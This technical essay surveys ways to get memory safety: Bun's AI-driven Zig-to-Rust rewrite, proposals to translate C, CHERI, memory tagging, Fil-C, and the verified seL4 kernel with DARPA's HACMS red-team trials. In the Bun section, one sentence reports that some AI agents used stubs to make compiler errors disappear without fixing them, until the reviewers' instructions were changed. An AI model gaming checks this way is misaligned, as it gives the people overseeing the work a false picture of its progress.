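The largest well-documented case is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, installs packages, runs tests and bundles code. It was written in Zig, a newer language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. Use-after-free bugs and memory leaks kept appearing despite continuous testing with AddressSanitizer. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to move all 535,496 lines to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Anthropic had bought Bun five months earlier.

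He and Claude first worked out how each common Zig pattern should look in Rust. Agents then traced every field of every data structure to determine how long its memory had to last, and recorded the answers in a table for other agents to follow. After a trial on three files, up to 64 agents at a time translated the remaining 1,445. For each piece of code, one agent wrote the Rust and at least two others, who saw only the changes, looked for reasons it was wrong.

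They caught one bug in code that had compiled, because the compiler cannot check for this kind of error. The new code gave a C library a pointer to an object that the library was supposed to close later, but Rust freed the object at the end of the current block. The library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again.

The first complete version had about 16,000 compiler errors. Some agents used stubs to get rid of errors without fixing them, until Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions. The agents then worked through Bun's test suite, which is in TypeScript and so did not depend on the language Bun was written in. On Linux, the suite has over 60,000 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the Rust version when the suite passed on all six platforms, with no test skipped or deleted. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices,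 or 31 cents a line. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

Two months later Sumner counted 19 regressions, all fixed by then. Many came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. Zig's `assert` evaluates its argument in every build, but Rust's `debug_assert!` disappears from release builds. One such line also added a file to a list, so the release builds that users ran skipped that step. In another case, an agent left a placeholder value that made a table too small. Large projects overflowed the table and triggered an off-by-one error inherited from the Zig code. The Rust version crashed, whereas Bun's Zig builds for Linux and macOS had no bounds checks and would have written past the end.

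About 4% of Bun's Rust is in `unsafe` blocks, close to the share in Android's Rust. Most of Bun's `unsafe` blocks are single lines that interact with C or C++ code. Bun still contains large libraries in those languages, including its JavaScript engine and SQLite, and the rewrite did not make those libraries any safer.

Andrew Kelley, who leads the Zig project, asks why anyone should trust tests that missed so many bugs in the old code to catch mistakes in a million new lines. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he calls the new code unreviewed. Sumner read a lot of it himself and checked that the AI reviewers were finding real discrepancies, but no person read it all. Kelley's objection to relying on the tests is strong for logic errors, as the 19 regressions confirm, but weaker for memory errors, because outside the unsafe blocks the compiler now rules out the memory bugs that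 the tests used to miss.

The Rust version has since had heavy use. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code adopted it in June, and Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the program. *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the first stable release on 20 August. The hosting service Prisma found that the Rust version behaved better than the old one under Prisma's own workloads, but warned that the unsafe code still needed an audit.

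Bun had unusual advantages. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* (Gergely) lists an engineer who knew the code thoroughly, an excellent test suite and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing the outcome. Other recent rewrites are less informative about replacing C. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a port to 800,000 lines of Rust. *Anthropic's Rust Rewrite Shows Where the Real Work in AI-Driven Migrations Lives* (Smith, 2026) covers a service that Anthropic moved from Python, which was already memory-safe, so the gain was speed.

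Older systems may need much more work than Bun did before translation can start. In December 2025 Galen Hunt of Microsoft advertised a job on a project that aimed to translate a million lines per engineer per month, then clarified that the project was research and that Microsoft was not rewriting Windows. Bun's translation briefly went faster than that. But *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, a response to the advertisement, warns the owners of tax and payment systems that most of the work comes before translation, when they must separate tangled components, write tests and arrange to run the old and new versions side by side.

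### The Great Refactor

In *The Great Refactor*, Bradley and Sastry propose using AI to translate C code into Rust in the open-source libraries that many other programs rely on. A non-profit organisation with a fixed lifetime would translate 100 million lines before 2030, starting with widely used libraries that have few maintainers. It would cost about $100 million over five years, of which the US government would pay $50–75 million and industry much of the rest. The budget includes $70 million for staff, $10 million for grants to open-source maintainers and $5 million for AI services.

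The AI budget comes to 5 cents a line. That would be more than enough at the price of Intel's libgit2 translation, which cost about 2 cents a line, but at Bun's price the bill would be $31 million. Fifteen Rust engineers would validate the translations over five years, so each would have to check about 1.3 million lines a year, or some 6,000 every working day. Nobody can review code carefully at that speed, so the plan depends almost entirely on automated equivalence checking.

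Bradley and Sastry estimate savings of $2 billion. They assume that fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000, that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, and that each exploited one costs $4.8 million. Removing one vulnerability therefore saves

$$\$3{,}000 + 0.005 \times \$4{,}800{,}000 = \$27{,}000$$

Savings of $2 billion then imply about 74,000 memory-safety flaws, or 740 per million lines. This is near Google's historical figure of 1,000 for C and C++, but that figure includes flaws that people have already fixed, and old libraries should have far fewer left. However, a flaw in a popular library can cost much more than $4.8 million. Bradley and Sastry put the cost of cleaning up after Heartbleed at $500 million or more, so preventing four such events would justify the whole estimate. The $2 billion figure is rough, but it suggests that the project could easily pay for itself if people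 install the new libraries.

The most serious objection is that translation can introduce new logic errors. An old C library contains years of fixes for odd cases, and a translation can lose them without failing a test. Ubuntu's Rust command-line tools, uutils, show the danger. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) notes that none of their 44 flaws was a memory bug. Bradley and Sastry answer that the project would translate in stages, compare old and new behaviour automatically and have experts check the important steps. They also argue that AI systems are better at finding faults in code than at avoiding them, which fits the experience with Bun's reviewers. Reboot's results on unseen tests suggest that the comparison needs to be much more thorough than running a library's existing tests. That seems achievable for a parser, because both versions can process billions of generated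 files, but it is harder for a library whose behaviour depends on timing, hardware or a long history of calls.

Another objection is that maintainers may be unable to read the translated code. Sumner addressed this by keeping the Rust as close as possible to the Zig, so that anyone who knew the old code could navigate the new version. But a close copy also keeps the old pointers, so it contains more unsafe code. TRACTOR aims for the Rust an expert would have written, which is safer and easier for newcomers but harder to compare with the original. Bun's team plans to make its code more idiomatic now that the faithful version works.

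Even readable Rust is of little use to a maintainer who doesn't know the language, and Rust experts are scarce. Bradley and Sastry propose involving maintainers early, paying some of them and providing AI tools to help with the change. That may work for a library with a willing team. A volunteer who has maintained a C library alone for twenty years could reasonably refuse, and the translation project would then have to maintain its own version and persuade everyone to switch. That volunteer might be more willing to accept Fil-C, a compiler that adds memory-safety checks to existing C code.

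## Making existing C code memory-safe with hardware and compilers

Fil-C is one of several ways to protect C code without translating it into another language. Either the processor or extra instructions from the compiler check each memory access as the program runs. The code to protect includes about 10 billion lines of C and 3 billion of C++ in open-source projects, compared with 40 million of Rust, according to counts cited in Jenkinson (2024).

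### From pointers to capabilities

On an ordinary processor, a pointer is only a number, and a program that changes the number can try to read whatever is at the new address. CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) replaces pointers with capabilities, which RISC-V International (2024), the maintainer of the open RISC-V processor standard, defines in a draft specification. The University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International have developed CHERI since 2010. Like a pointer, a capability contains an address, but it also contains bounds (the lowest and highest bytes it can be used to reach) and permissions such as reading or writing. A one-bit validity tag shows whether the capability is genuine, and the hardware keeps this tag where programs cannot write to it directly.

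When the computer starts, its first software receives capabilities that cover all of memory. Every other capability derives from these, through instructions that can narrow bounds or remove permissions but cannot widen bounds or add permissions. If a program writes ordinary data over any part of a stored capability, the hardware clears its tag. An attacker who overwrites a pointer with chosen bytes therefore gets an invalid capability. Trying to use it causes a trap, in which the processor interrupts the program and the operating system normally stops it.

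Suppose a server allocates exactly 23 bytes, starting at address 4096, for a heartbeat message with a four-byte payload. The memory allocator holds a capability for a large region, derives a narrower one for those 23 bytes and returns it. The server adds 3 to the address to skip the header, and now holds this capability:

```
address        4099            first byte of the payload
bounds         4096 to 4118    the 23 bytes of the message
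permissions    read, write
validity tag   1
```

The attacker states a length of 65,535 bytes, so the server starts copying that many. It copies the payload and padding from addresses 4099 to 4118, which are in bounds. Address 4119 is out of bounds, so the processor traps before the server sends a reply, and the key does not leak even though the code still lacks a length check.

This protection depends on how closely the bounds fit the data. If the server kept its messages in one large buffer, the capability would cover the whole buffer unless a programmer narrowed it, and the reply could contain an earlier visitor's data, as in Unangst's Rust program. By default, CHERI compilers also do not narrow the bounds when a program takes a pointer to one field of a larger structure, so an overflow into the next field goes undetected. Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Should Your Database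 Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?*, measured no slowdown from turning this narrowing on, but doing so breaks some programs.

### Compartments and freed memory

CHERI can also divide a program into compartments, because code can reach only the memory for which it can obtain a capability. A browser could give its image decoder capabilities for only the image and some working memory. The decoder would call the rest of the browser through sealed capabilities, which it cannot alter or use to read memory. An attacker who took over the decoder still could not reach the user's passwords. The seL4 kernel uses capabilities in a similar way, but to separate whole programs rather than parts of one. The CHERI Research Centre at Cambridge runs its website on a compartmentalised version of the NGINX web server.

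Capability bounds do not prevent use after free. After a program frees a block, any old capability for it still has a valid tag and correct bounds, so it passes every check. Programs can copy capabilities freely, and *PoisonCap* (2026) notes that no central table tracks them. Revoking access to a block therefore means searching memory and the processor's registers for every copy and clearing its tag, as *PICASSO* (2026) explains.

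To avoid a search after every `free`, the allocator puts freed blocks in quarantine. From time to time, a sweep clears the tags of all capabilities that point into these blocks, and the allocator can reuse the blocks only after that. Before the sweep, a faulty program can still read a freed block's old contents, but an attacker cannot have put a new object in the block. Meignan--Masson and colleagues report that CheriBSD, a version of the FreeBSD operating system for CHERI, supports revocation and that Linux for Morello does not.

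### How much CHERI would have stopped

Most of the evidence comes from Morello, a prototype processor that Arm built with CHERI and shipped on boards in 2022, according to Watson (2024). Existing code needs few changes to run on CHERI. Developers who moved about 6 million lines of desktop software changed roughly 1,600 of them (0.026%). The database PostgreSQL and the browser engine WebKit needed changes to fewer than 0.1% of lines. Code that keeps a pointer in an ordinary integer variable often has to be changed, because the pointer loses its bounds and tag there.

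The number of lines changed understates the work of porting software to CHERI, because developers also have to find the lines that need changing. Porting the FreeBSD kernel took seven months. Meignan--Masson and colleagues could not port MySQL because it depends on OpenSSL, for which they found no suitable CHERI version. Their port of the database DuckDB ran only simple queries.

Estimates of the share of past vulnerabilities that CHERI would have stopped vary widely. In the desktop software, they are 43% for the KDE desktop, 82% for the Qt toolkit, 91% for the X11 window system and 100% for other supporting libraries, most of which process images. For operating-system kernels, the estimate is 35% without revocation and 61% with it, so omitting revocation loses almost half the benefit. In a comparison with Rust, CHERI would have blocked an estimated 70% of vulnerabilities (38% without revocation)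 and Rust 84%. These figures are judgements about old flaws and do not measure what attackers could do against a CHERI system after studying it.

CCC's conference talk *CHERI and Arm Morello* introduces machine-checked proofs that the architecture's design provides the intended security. *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux* (2026) cites a 2025 proof, Morello-Cerise, of strong encapsulation on Morello. Roughly, this means that untrusted code cannot reach another component's private memory, whatever instructions it runs. Such proofs are about how the instructions are defined, so they would not reveal a mistake in a chip's circuits or an allocator that returns capabilities with bounds that are too wide.

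### Memory tagging

Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) requires fewer changes to software but gives a weaker guarantee. It divides memory into 16-byte pieces and gives each a four-bit tag. Each pointer also carries a tag, in bits that the address does not need. If the two tags differ when the program uses the pointer, the processor reports a fault. The allocator gives neighbouring blocks different tags, to catch overflows, and changes a block's tag when the program frees it, to catch uses after free.

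Four bits allow only 16 tags, so a bad pointer sometimes has the right one by chance. In 200 trials of each error, Meignan--Masson and colleagues found that MTE caught 89% of out-of-bounds accesses and 88% of uses after free. That is very good for finding bugs, but an attacker may be able to try again. If each attempt independently had an 11% chance of getting past the check, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts did so would be

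$$1 - 0.89^{20} \approx 90\%$$

The failed attempts would crash the program, which gives the defender a chance to notice. An attacker who can learn the tags does not need to guess. Researchers have bypassed MTE on Google's Pixel phones by using a side channel in the processor to find the tags.

Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes those attacks and presents Apple's own version of tagging, which launched in September 2025 (MacRumors, *iPhone 17 Introduces 'Groundbreaking' New Memory Security Feature*, 2025). Apple's allocators first separate objects by type, so tags only have to distinguish objects of the same type. The hardware uses a revised form of Arm's extension that makes it harder for an attacker to get from tagged memory to untagged memory, such as global variables. Further measures keep the tags secret. The protection is always on for the kernel and more than 70 processes.

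Apple's attack team tried to rebuild exploit chains that spyware makers had used against iPhones. It could not get any of them to work, even after substituting new bugs for the ones the protection blocked. This is better evidence than a count of old vulnerabilities because the attackers could adapt, though Apple chose the chains and judged the results. The protection still misses overflows inside a single allocation, which Apple considers extremely rare.

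Meignan--Masson and colleagues tried both CHERI and MTE on six databases:

| Database | Lines of C and C++ | Lines added for CHERI | CHERI slowdown | Lines added for MTE | MTE slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redis | 281,000 | 140 | 5% | 61 | 1% |
| LevelDB | 93,000 | 12 | 53% | 13 | 7% |
| SQLite | 404,000 | 35 | none measurable | 15 | none measurable |
| LadyBugDB | 370,000 | 55 | negligible | 63 | 9–14% |
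| DuckDB | 986,000 | incomplete port | – | 225 | up to 5% |
| MySQL | 4.07 million | no port | – | 56 | up to 6% |

The paper summarises CHERI's overhead as 20–60%, but only LevelDB is in that range. LevelDB holds recent data in a structure full of pointers, and the capabilities that replace them on the Morello prototype are twice the size, so fewer fit in the processor's cache. Memory use rose by as much as 66% in the databases with the most pointers. A commercial chip might do better. LadyBugDB ran slower with MTE than with CHERI, partly because some of its queries allocate many pieces of memory and the allocator has to tag each one.

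### Fil-C

Fil-C, a compiler by Filip Pizlo, works on processors that people already own. In *A simplified model of Fil-C*, the compiler gives each pointer variable a hidden companion that leads to a record of the object's location and size. It then puts a check before each access, roughly like this:

```c
check(p_record, &p[i], sizeof p[i]);   /* added by the compiler */
x = p[i];
```

If a check fails, Fil-C stops the program. When the program frees an object, Fil-C marks it as freed but leaves a garbage collector to reclaim the memory, so an old pointer cannot end up pointing to a new object. Fil-C has no equivalent of Rust's `unsafe` blocks for switching the checks off.

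Speed was the main difficulty. One early design made programs about 200 times slower. The current one slows them by a factor of about 1.5 in good cases and 4 in bad ones, according to mohakchugh.is-a.dev (2026). Most of Reboot's Rust translations slowed down no more than programs do with Fil-C in good cases. A writer for the Linux news site LWN used the Bash shell compiled with Fil-C and noticed no difference, but Bash spends most of its time running other programs. Fil-C also needs more memory, because each stored pointer has a companion that takes up about as much space, and freed objects stay in memory until the collector removes them.

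Many programs, including CPython and the remote-login program OpenSSH, run under Fil-C with few or no changes. However, Fil-C code cannot link to ordinary C libraries, so a user has to recompile every library the program needs. The kernel also remains ordinary C. Fil-C may still be a good choice for a server that spends most of its time waiting for the network.

### Retrofitting or rewriting

Watson, Chisnall and colleagues (2024) argue in *CHERI* that CHERI may be the quickest way to get memory safety into wide use. The commercial case, according to a talk published by InfoQ, is that makers of embedded devices recompile their code all the time but would quickly turn away a salesperson who asked them to rewrite twenty years of C.

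AI translation has weakened the cost argument for retrofitting. At Bun's 31 cents a line, translating all 13 billion lines of open-source C and C++ would cost about $4 billion, and a project like the Great Refactor needs to translate only a small part of that code. The stronger argument for retrofitting is that it barely changes the program's logic. The owner does not have to show that a million new lines behave like the old ones, whereas Reboot's translations failed unseen tests of whether they matched the original behaviour.

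A trap prevents a takeover but stops the program. Until someone added the missing length check, an attacker could keep a CHERI server offline by resending the Heartbleed message. Rust's bounds checks can also stop a program, but its compiler rejects most use-after-free bugs before the program runs. In retrofitted C, each of those bugs remains a possible crash. *Secure Rewind and Discard on ARM Morello* (2024) explores recovering from traps by running risky code in a compartment and returning the program to an earlier state. Safe Rust does not let a program read memory it has not yet written to, but neither CHERI nor MTE detects such reads, so a new block can expose data left from its previous use unless the allocator clears it.

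New hardware also spreads slowly. CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) found that most users were still evaluating CHERI or running early pilots, and listed the shortage of production chips among the main barriers. Small processors are furthest along. CHERIoT (2025) released version 1.0 of a CHERI microcontroller design that began at Microsoft. SCI Semiconductor has made its first chips with that design and had orders worth more than £2 million by September 2026, according to Today's Startup News' *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M as Its Memory-Safe Chip Goes From Concept to* (2026). For processors that can run Linux, lowRISC has released an open design and is seeking partners to manufacture it (*CHERI-Mocha memory safe compute subsystem is now open*).

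The RISC-V standard for CHERI is unfinished too. In a ballot that closed on 1 July 2026, 20 members supported giving the group writing it another year and none objected, according to RISC-V International's *RISC-V Vote Status*. The widely used LLVM compiler project added its first support for the draft in May, in LLVM's *[RISC-V][MC] Introduce initial support for RVY (CHERI)* (2026). None of this helps machines already in service, some of which will run for decades. Apple could move faster because it designs the chip, the operating system and the phone, but iPhones older than the iPhone 17 do not have the tagging hardware.

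For the next few years, most owners of C code on existing machines can choose between using Fil-C and translating the code to Rust. The choice depends largely on how much speed they can give up and how well they can test a translation. CHERI makes most sense for new devices that will run a lot of old C. It could also protect translated programs, since it checks memory accesses in `unsafe` blocks and in the C libraries that Rust code calls. Developers are adapting the Rust compiler to support it.

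CHERI still relies on the kernel to give each program the right capabilities. A kernel with a logic error could give one program a valid capability for another program's data, and the hardware would allow every access.

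## Verified kernels that isolate the parts of a system

An attacker who takes over the kernel controls the whole machine. Mainstream operating systems are hard to defend because they are large. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) estimates that they have tens of millions of lines of code and, as a rule of thumb, one to three bugs per 1,000 lines. Even if most of those bugs are harmless, many would remain for attackers to exploit.

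A microkernel contains only the code that must run with full control of the processor, typically tens of thousands of lines. Device drivers, file systems and network software run as ordinary programs, each in its own memory. An attacker who takes over a network driver can misuse the network, but can reach other programs only through channels the system's designer set up. A small kernel can still have bugs, and Heiser points to critical vulnerabilities in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, three commercial systems built on microkernels. Heiser's group, now at UNSW Sydney, created seL4, which in 2009 became the first kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification.

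### Capabilities in seL4

seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C. It provides threads, separate memory spaces, message passing, interrupts and control over processor time, and leaves everything else to the programs that run on it. A program can use a resource only if it holds a capability for it. Unlike CHERI, seL4 keeps its capabilities in kernel memory, and programs refer to them by number.

Suppose a web server keeps its private key in one program and handles network traffic in another. They communicate through an endpoint, a kernel object for passing messages, and hold these capabilities:

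```
network program    its own memory    send on endpoint E
key program        its own memory    receive on endpoint E
```

A flaw like Heartbleed in the network program would not expose the key, but an attacker who took over that program could still send requests to the key program. The key program therefore has to restrict what it signs.

Capabilities also prevent confused-deputy attacks, in which a program with few rights tricks a more privileged program into misusing its rights. For example, a user who can't write to a billing file might name it as the output file for a service that can. On seL4, the user would have to supply a capability for the file, which they don't have.

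The seL4 kernel does not allocate memory as it runs. When the system starts, the kernel gives the first program capabilities for all free memory, and that program shares it out. To create a thread, a program must give the kernel some of its own memory to hold the thread's record, so no program can exhaust the kernel's memory and bring down the others.

### From the specification to the binary

seL4's abstract specification describes, in logic, what each system call does to the kernel's state. The central theorem is that the C code refines this specification. Let *e* be any sequence of events that reach the kernel, such as system calls and interrupts. Let *B*<sub>C</sub>(*e*) be the set of results that the C code could produce and *B*<sub>S</sub>(*e*) the set that the specification allows. Refinement means that

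$$B_C(e) \subseteq B_S(e) \quad \text{for every } e$$

The code can do only what the specification allows, which may include several results but never a crash. If some sequence of system calls could make the kernel read out of bounds, the code would violate the specification and nobody could prove the theorem. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* lists buffer overflows, null pointer errors and arithmetic overflows among the mistakes that the theorem excludes.

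There are infinitely many sequences of events, so the proof works one step at a time, like the induction for the `copy` function. It uses a relation *R* that holds between a state *a* of the specification and a state *c* of the C program when *c* correctly represents *a*. The specification might describe the threads waiting to run as a simple list, for instance, while the C code links their records with pointers. *R* would then require that following the pointers gives the same list. For each step, the verifiers prove

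$$R(a,c) \ \text{and}\ c \to c' \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{some } a' \text{ exists with } a \to a' \ \text{and}\ R(a',c')$$

Whenever the code moves from *c* to *c′*, the specification permits a matching step from *a* to *a′*, and the new states still correspond. So if the states correspond when the kernel starts, they will still correspond after every step.

Another proof connects the C code to the binary. An automatic tool compares the machine code that the compiler GCC produced for seL4 with the formal model of the C code used in the main proof. If they match, users don't have to trust GCC, which is much larger than seL4.

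A kernel could correctly implement an insecure specification, so the seL4 team also proved that the specification enforces integrity, availability and confidentiality. These proofs start from an access-control policy, which lists what each component may do to the others. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a supporting theorem, authority confinement, which establishes that no component can gain more authority than the policy gives it. Integrity means that a component can change only what the policy lets it change. In the web server, the network program could affect only itself, the key program's message buffer and whether the key program is waiting for a message. Availability means that a component cannot interfere with another's access to resources. Confidentiality means that a component cannot learn about another without permission.

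If the specification guarantees integrity, code that refines it does too, because the code has no behaviours that the specification lacks. Confidentiality is harder to preserve because it is defined by comparing two runs. If the specification let the kernel return either 0 or 1, code that returned one bit of a secret key would still be a valid refinement. The specification must therefore leave no such choice where a program could observe the result.

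The confidentiality proof also used to require a fixed processor timetable compiled into the kernel. In June 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, announced a verified way to switch between timetables, so a system can use longer time slices while it starts up and shorter ones afterwards.

The trusted base still includes the hardware and the unverified parts of the kernel, which Trustworthy Systems puts at about 600 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines that run only at start-up. The proofs also assume that the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly, and they do not cover information leaks through timing.

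### How much work the proof took

Published figures for the effort involved differ because they count different things. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports two person-years for designing and writing the kernel, 11 for proving it correct and nine for developing the verification tools. It also gives a total of 13 for the kernel and the proof. Kleppmann's figure of 20 matches the proof and the tools together, while Heiser counts only the 11 for the proof. Someone verifying a similar kernel today could reuse many of the tools, so the lower figures are the better guide to the effort needed.

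The first proof had about 200,000 lines for 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 lines of proof per line of code. It has since grown to well over a million lines. By comparison, CompCert, a verified C compiler, took three person-years. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. A compiler has a short specification, since the output only has to mean the same as the source, and each stage can have its own proof. A kernel needs a long specification, and its parts depend heavily on one another.

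Verification did not make seL4 slow. seL4 took 227 processor cycles to send a message, while a comparable unverified microkernel took 206. Heiser thinks that the proof cost no more than conventional methods for developing highly trusted software, but that such an effort is worthwhile only for a kernel that many systems can reuse.

### Which versions of seL4 have proofs

Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that downloading seL4 does not guarantee a verified kernel, because the proofs apply only to certain configurations. The table combines information from Proofcraft's announcements, the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*.

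| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Proof reaches the binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 32-bit Arm with virtual machines | yes | no | no | no |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality | June 2026 | no | no | no |
| 64-bit Arm (AArch64) | yes | 2025 | August 2026 | no |
| 64-bit x86 | yes, without the fast path for messages | no | no | no |

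The AArch64 confidentiality proof matters because many devices use AArch64 processors. The proof had to account for virtual-machine and floating-point registers, which can keep their contents when the kernel switches from one program to another.

Mixed-criticality scheduling lets urgent and less urgent tasks share a processor safely. Heiser gives the example of a control loop that needs 20 milliseconds of processing every 100 milliseconds. If the loop always had priority, the machine might lose network packets while the loop ran. The mixed-criticality version can let a network driver interrupt the loop for at most two microseconds in every ten, which leaves the loop enough time to meet its deadline. Proofcraft is now adapting the functional-correctness proof to AArch64.

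All these proofs are for a single processor core. Today's multicore version uses one lock for the whole kernel, which can add around 50% overhead to critical operations, according to a UNSW contribution to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026). The main alternative is to run a separate copy of the kernel on each core, and Proofcraft is extending the proofs to cover it.

Drivers run outside the kernel, and its proofs do not cover them. The kernel normally confines a faulty driver, but some devices can write directly to memory, and no verified configuration covers the hardware that restricts this access. Galois has verified an existing Ethernet driver written in C, but it first had to reconstruct a model of the device from a data sheet.

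### Flaws that the proofs did and did not cover

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes three security flaws fixed in July 2026. The worst was in an unverified configuration for 64-bit x86. A malicious virtual machine and the program that manages it could together make the kernel jump to an address the attacker chose, giving the attacker full control of the computer.

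The other two flaws also affected verified configurations. On 32-bit Arm, a program with the right capabilities could crash the whole system by asking the kernel to perform cache maintenance on a page of memory that was no longer mapped. The proof missed the crash because it assumed that cache maintenance was correct. The two standard frameworks for building seL4 systems do not give components the capabilities this attack requires. The second flaw was that the kernel failed to save and restore an Arm register when switching between virtual machines, so one machine could overwrite another's value. The proofs had also assumed that this switching was correct.

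Verification also exposed bugs. The seL4 Foundation credits the mixed-criticality proofs with finding several of the issues fixed in the release, but does not identify them. Bugs can remain in unverified code for a long time. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) fixed an x86 crash that had been present since version 4.0.0. Its *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) fixed a null pointer error in a multicore configuration, the kind of mistake that a functional-correctness proof excludes.

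seL4 version 17.0.0 followed an audit of unverified configurations and of the unproved code in verified ones. Anthropic reported a number of the flaws, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. None of the flaws contradicts a theorem about seL4, but the cache bug could have crashed a system running a verified configuration.

### DARPA's HACMS programme

The best evidence that isolation works under attack comes from DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Its aircraft researchers worked on a quadcopter with open-source software and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. DARPA hired a red team, professional testers who try to break into a system as attackers would.

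The red team first attacked the original vehicles, with six weeks of access and all the documentation and source code. It took over the quadcopter in flight by commanding it to ignore its operator and crashing the operator's computer. In 2013 the team gained enough control of the helicopter to crash it or fly it anywhere.

In the first of three 18-month phases, the researchers replaced the quadcopter's software but did not yet use seL4. Galois created Ivory, a language that generates memory-safe C, and rewrote the flight control and radio software in it. The team proved that the quadcopter was memory-safe, would drop every malformed or unauthenticated message, and would eventually deliver every valid message it received to the motor controller. After another six weeks with the source code, the red team found no way to break in by radio.

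Few owners can replace all their software, so the second phase deliberately kept some that nobody had verified. The quadcopter now had two computers. One flew it, and the other, the mission computer, ran seL4 and communicated with the ground. The camera software and Wi-Fi stayed on Linux, inside a virtual machine that seL4 isolated from everything else:

```
ground station <-> radio <-> crypto component <-> flight computer
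                                    ^
                                    |
                      Linux virtual machine
                       (camera and Wi-Fi)
```

The crypto component held the keys and forwarded only authenticated commands to the flight computer. Linux could send this component messages, such as results from the camera, but could not read its memory or contact the flight computer directly. An attacker who controlled Linux would therefore also have to find a flaw in the crypto component or in seL4.

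Setting this up by hand would have been error-prone, because a system of this size contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and one wrong capability could open a path around the crypto component. The researchers instead specified the components and their connections in a tool called CAmkES, which generated the connecting code and the initial capabilities, along with machine-checked proofs that both matched the specification. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, Boeing's engineers, who were not verification experts, did most of the restructuring of the vehicles' software.

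This time the red team also received administrator access to Linux, so it could run any code there. In six weeks it could not break out of the virtual machine or disrupt either vehicle's flight. In one test it attacked from inside the quadcopter's Linux system during flight and destroyed the camera software, but the quadcopter flew on normally. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* records that the helicopter had flown with seL4 by July 2015. Its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

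The third phase added attacks by insiders and suppliers. The helicopter received a verified geofence, a program that overrides other software to keep the aircraft inside a set area. In February 2017 it flew a mission near Mesa, Arizona, with malicious camera software on board and a virus introduced on a USB stick during maintenance. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) explains that the helicopter normally used its USB port to store flight data. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew safely and the safety pilot never touched the controls.

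Comparing the original vehicles with the new ones exaggerates what the proofs contributed. The original quadcopter had no real security, so adding authentication alone would have stopped some of the red team's attacks. The test that gave the red team administrator access is more informative because the attackers were already inside the computer and had to get past the isolation.

The tests also left out radio jamming and attacks on the hardware and the cryptography, which the researchers assumed were sound. They had no proof that the whole vehicle was secure. Isolation also does not stop a component from sending false information through a channel it is permitted to use. The helicopter's camera can guide it into an orbit around a point on the ground, so a malicious camera could plausibly send it to the wrong place within the geofence.

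A red team's failure to find anything in six weeks is the same kind of evidence as any other unsuccessful search. At the 2021 DEF CON hacking conference, DARPA invited visitors to take over an seL4-based drone, and nobody succeeded. Today's AI systems can search for longer and try many more approaches. The theorems about seL4 hold however long the search lasts, so an attacker would do better to look for a flaw in the theorems' assumptions or in unverified code such as the crypto component.

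### Other verified and separation kernels

A separation kernel divides a computer into partitions that can communicate only through permitted channels. seL4 can serve as one, as it did in HACMS. CertiKOS, another verified kernel, took much less work than seL4. Fisher and colleagues list a version with 2,000 lines of code and 18,500 lines of proof that took one person-year. It made most operations in a standard benchmark less than twice as slow. Fisher and colleagues consider CertiKOS a research prototype, whereas companies use seL4 in products. The CertiKOS project has also worked on verified concurrency, which seL4's proofs do not yet cover.

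Commercial microkernels have been far more successful in the market. QNX runs in more than 275 million cars, according to a Fraunhofer talk in the seL4 Foundation's summit programme. Heiser objects that QNX and its competitors have had critical vulnerabilities and rely on access-control lists, which leave them open to confused-deputy attacks. Heiser is one of seL4's creators, so he is not a neutral judge, and a vulnerability in a microkernel-based system may be in a driver or service outside the kernel. Still, seL4's proofs are open source, so a buyer can check them.

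### Building products on seL4

The Chinese carmaker NIO has used seL4 in electric cars since it launched the ONVO L60 in 2024. It is also used in national security systems and in voice communication between aircraft and the ground. The British government's National Cyber Security Centre has worked with seL4 for ten years. ABB, which makes control systems for energy and transport, has evaluated seL4 as a way to run safety-critical functions and less important services on the same hardware. These uses show that companies can build products on seL4, but HACMS is better evidence of how well it resists attack.

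Heiser admits that seL4 is not easy to use and calls it "the assembly language of OSes". The kernel comes without a file system, networking or device drivers. Designing a fast and flexible system on top of it takes expertise that few people have. Most successful deployments so far have involved seL4's creators or companies that hired several UNSW graduates.

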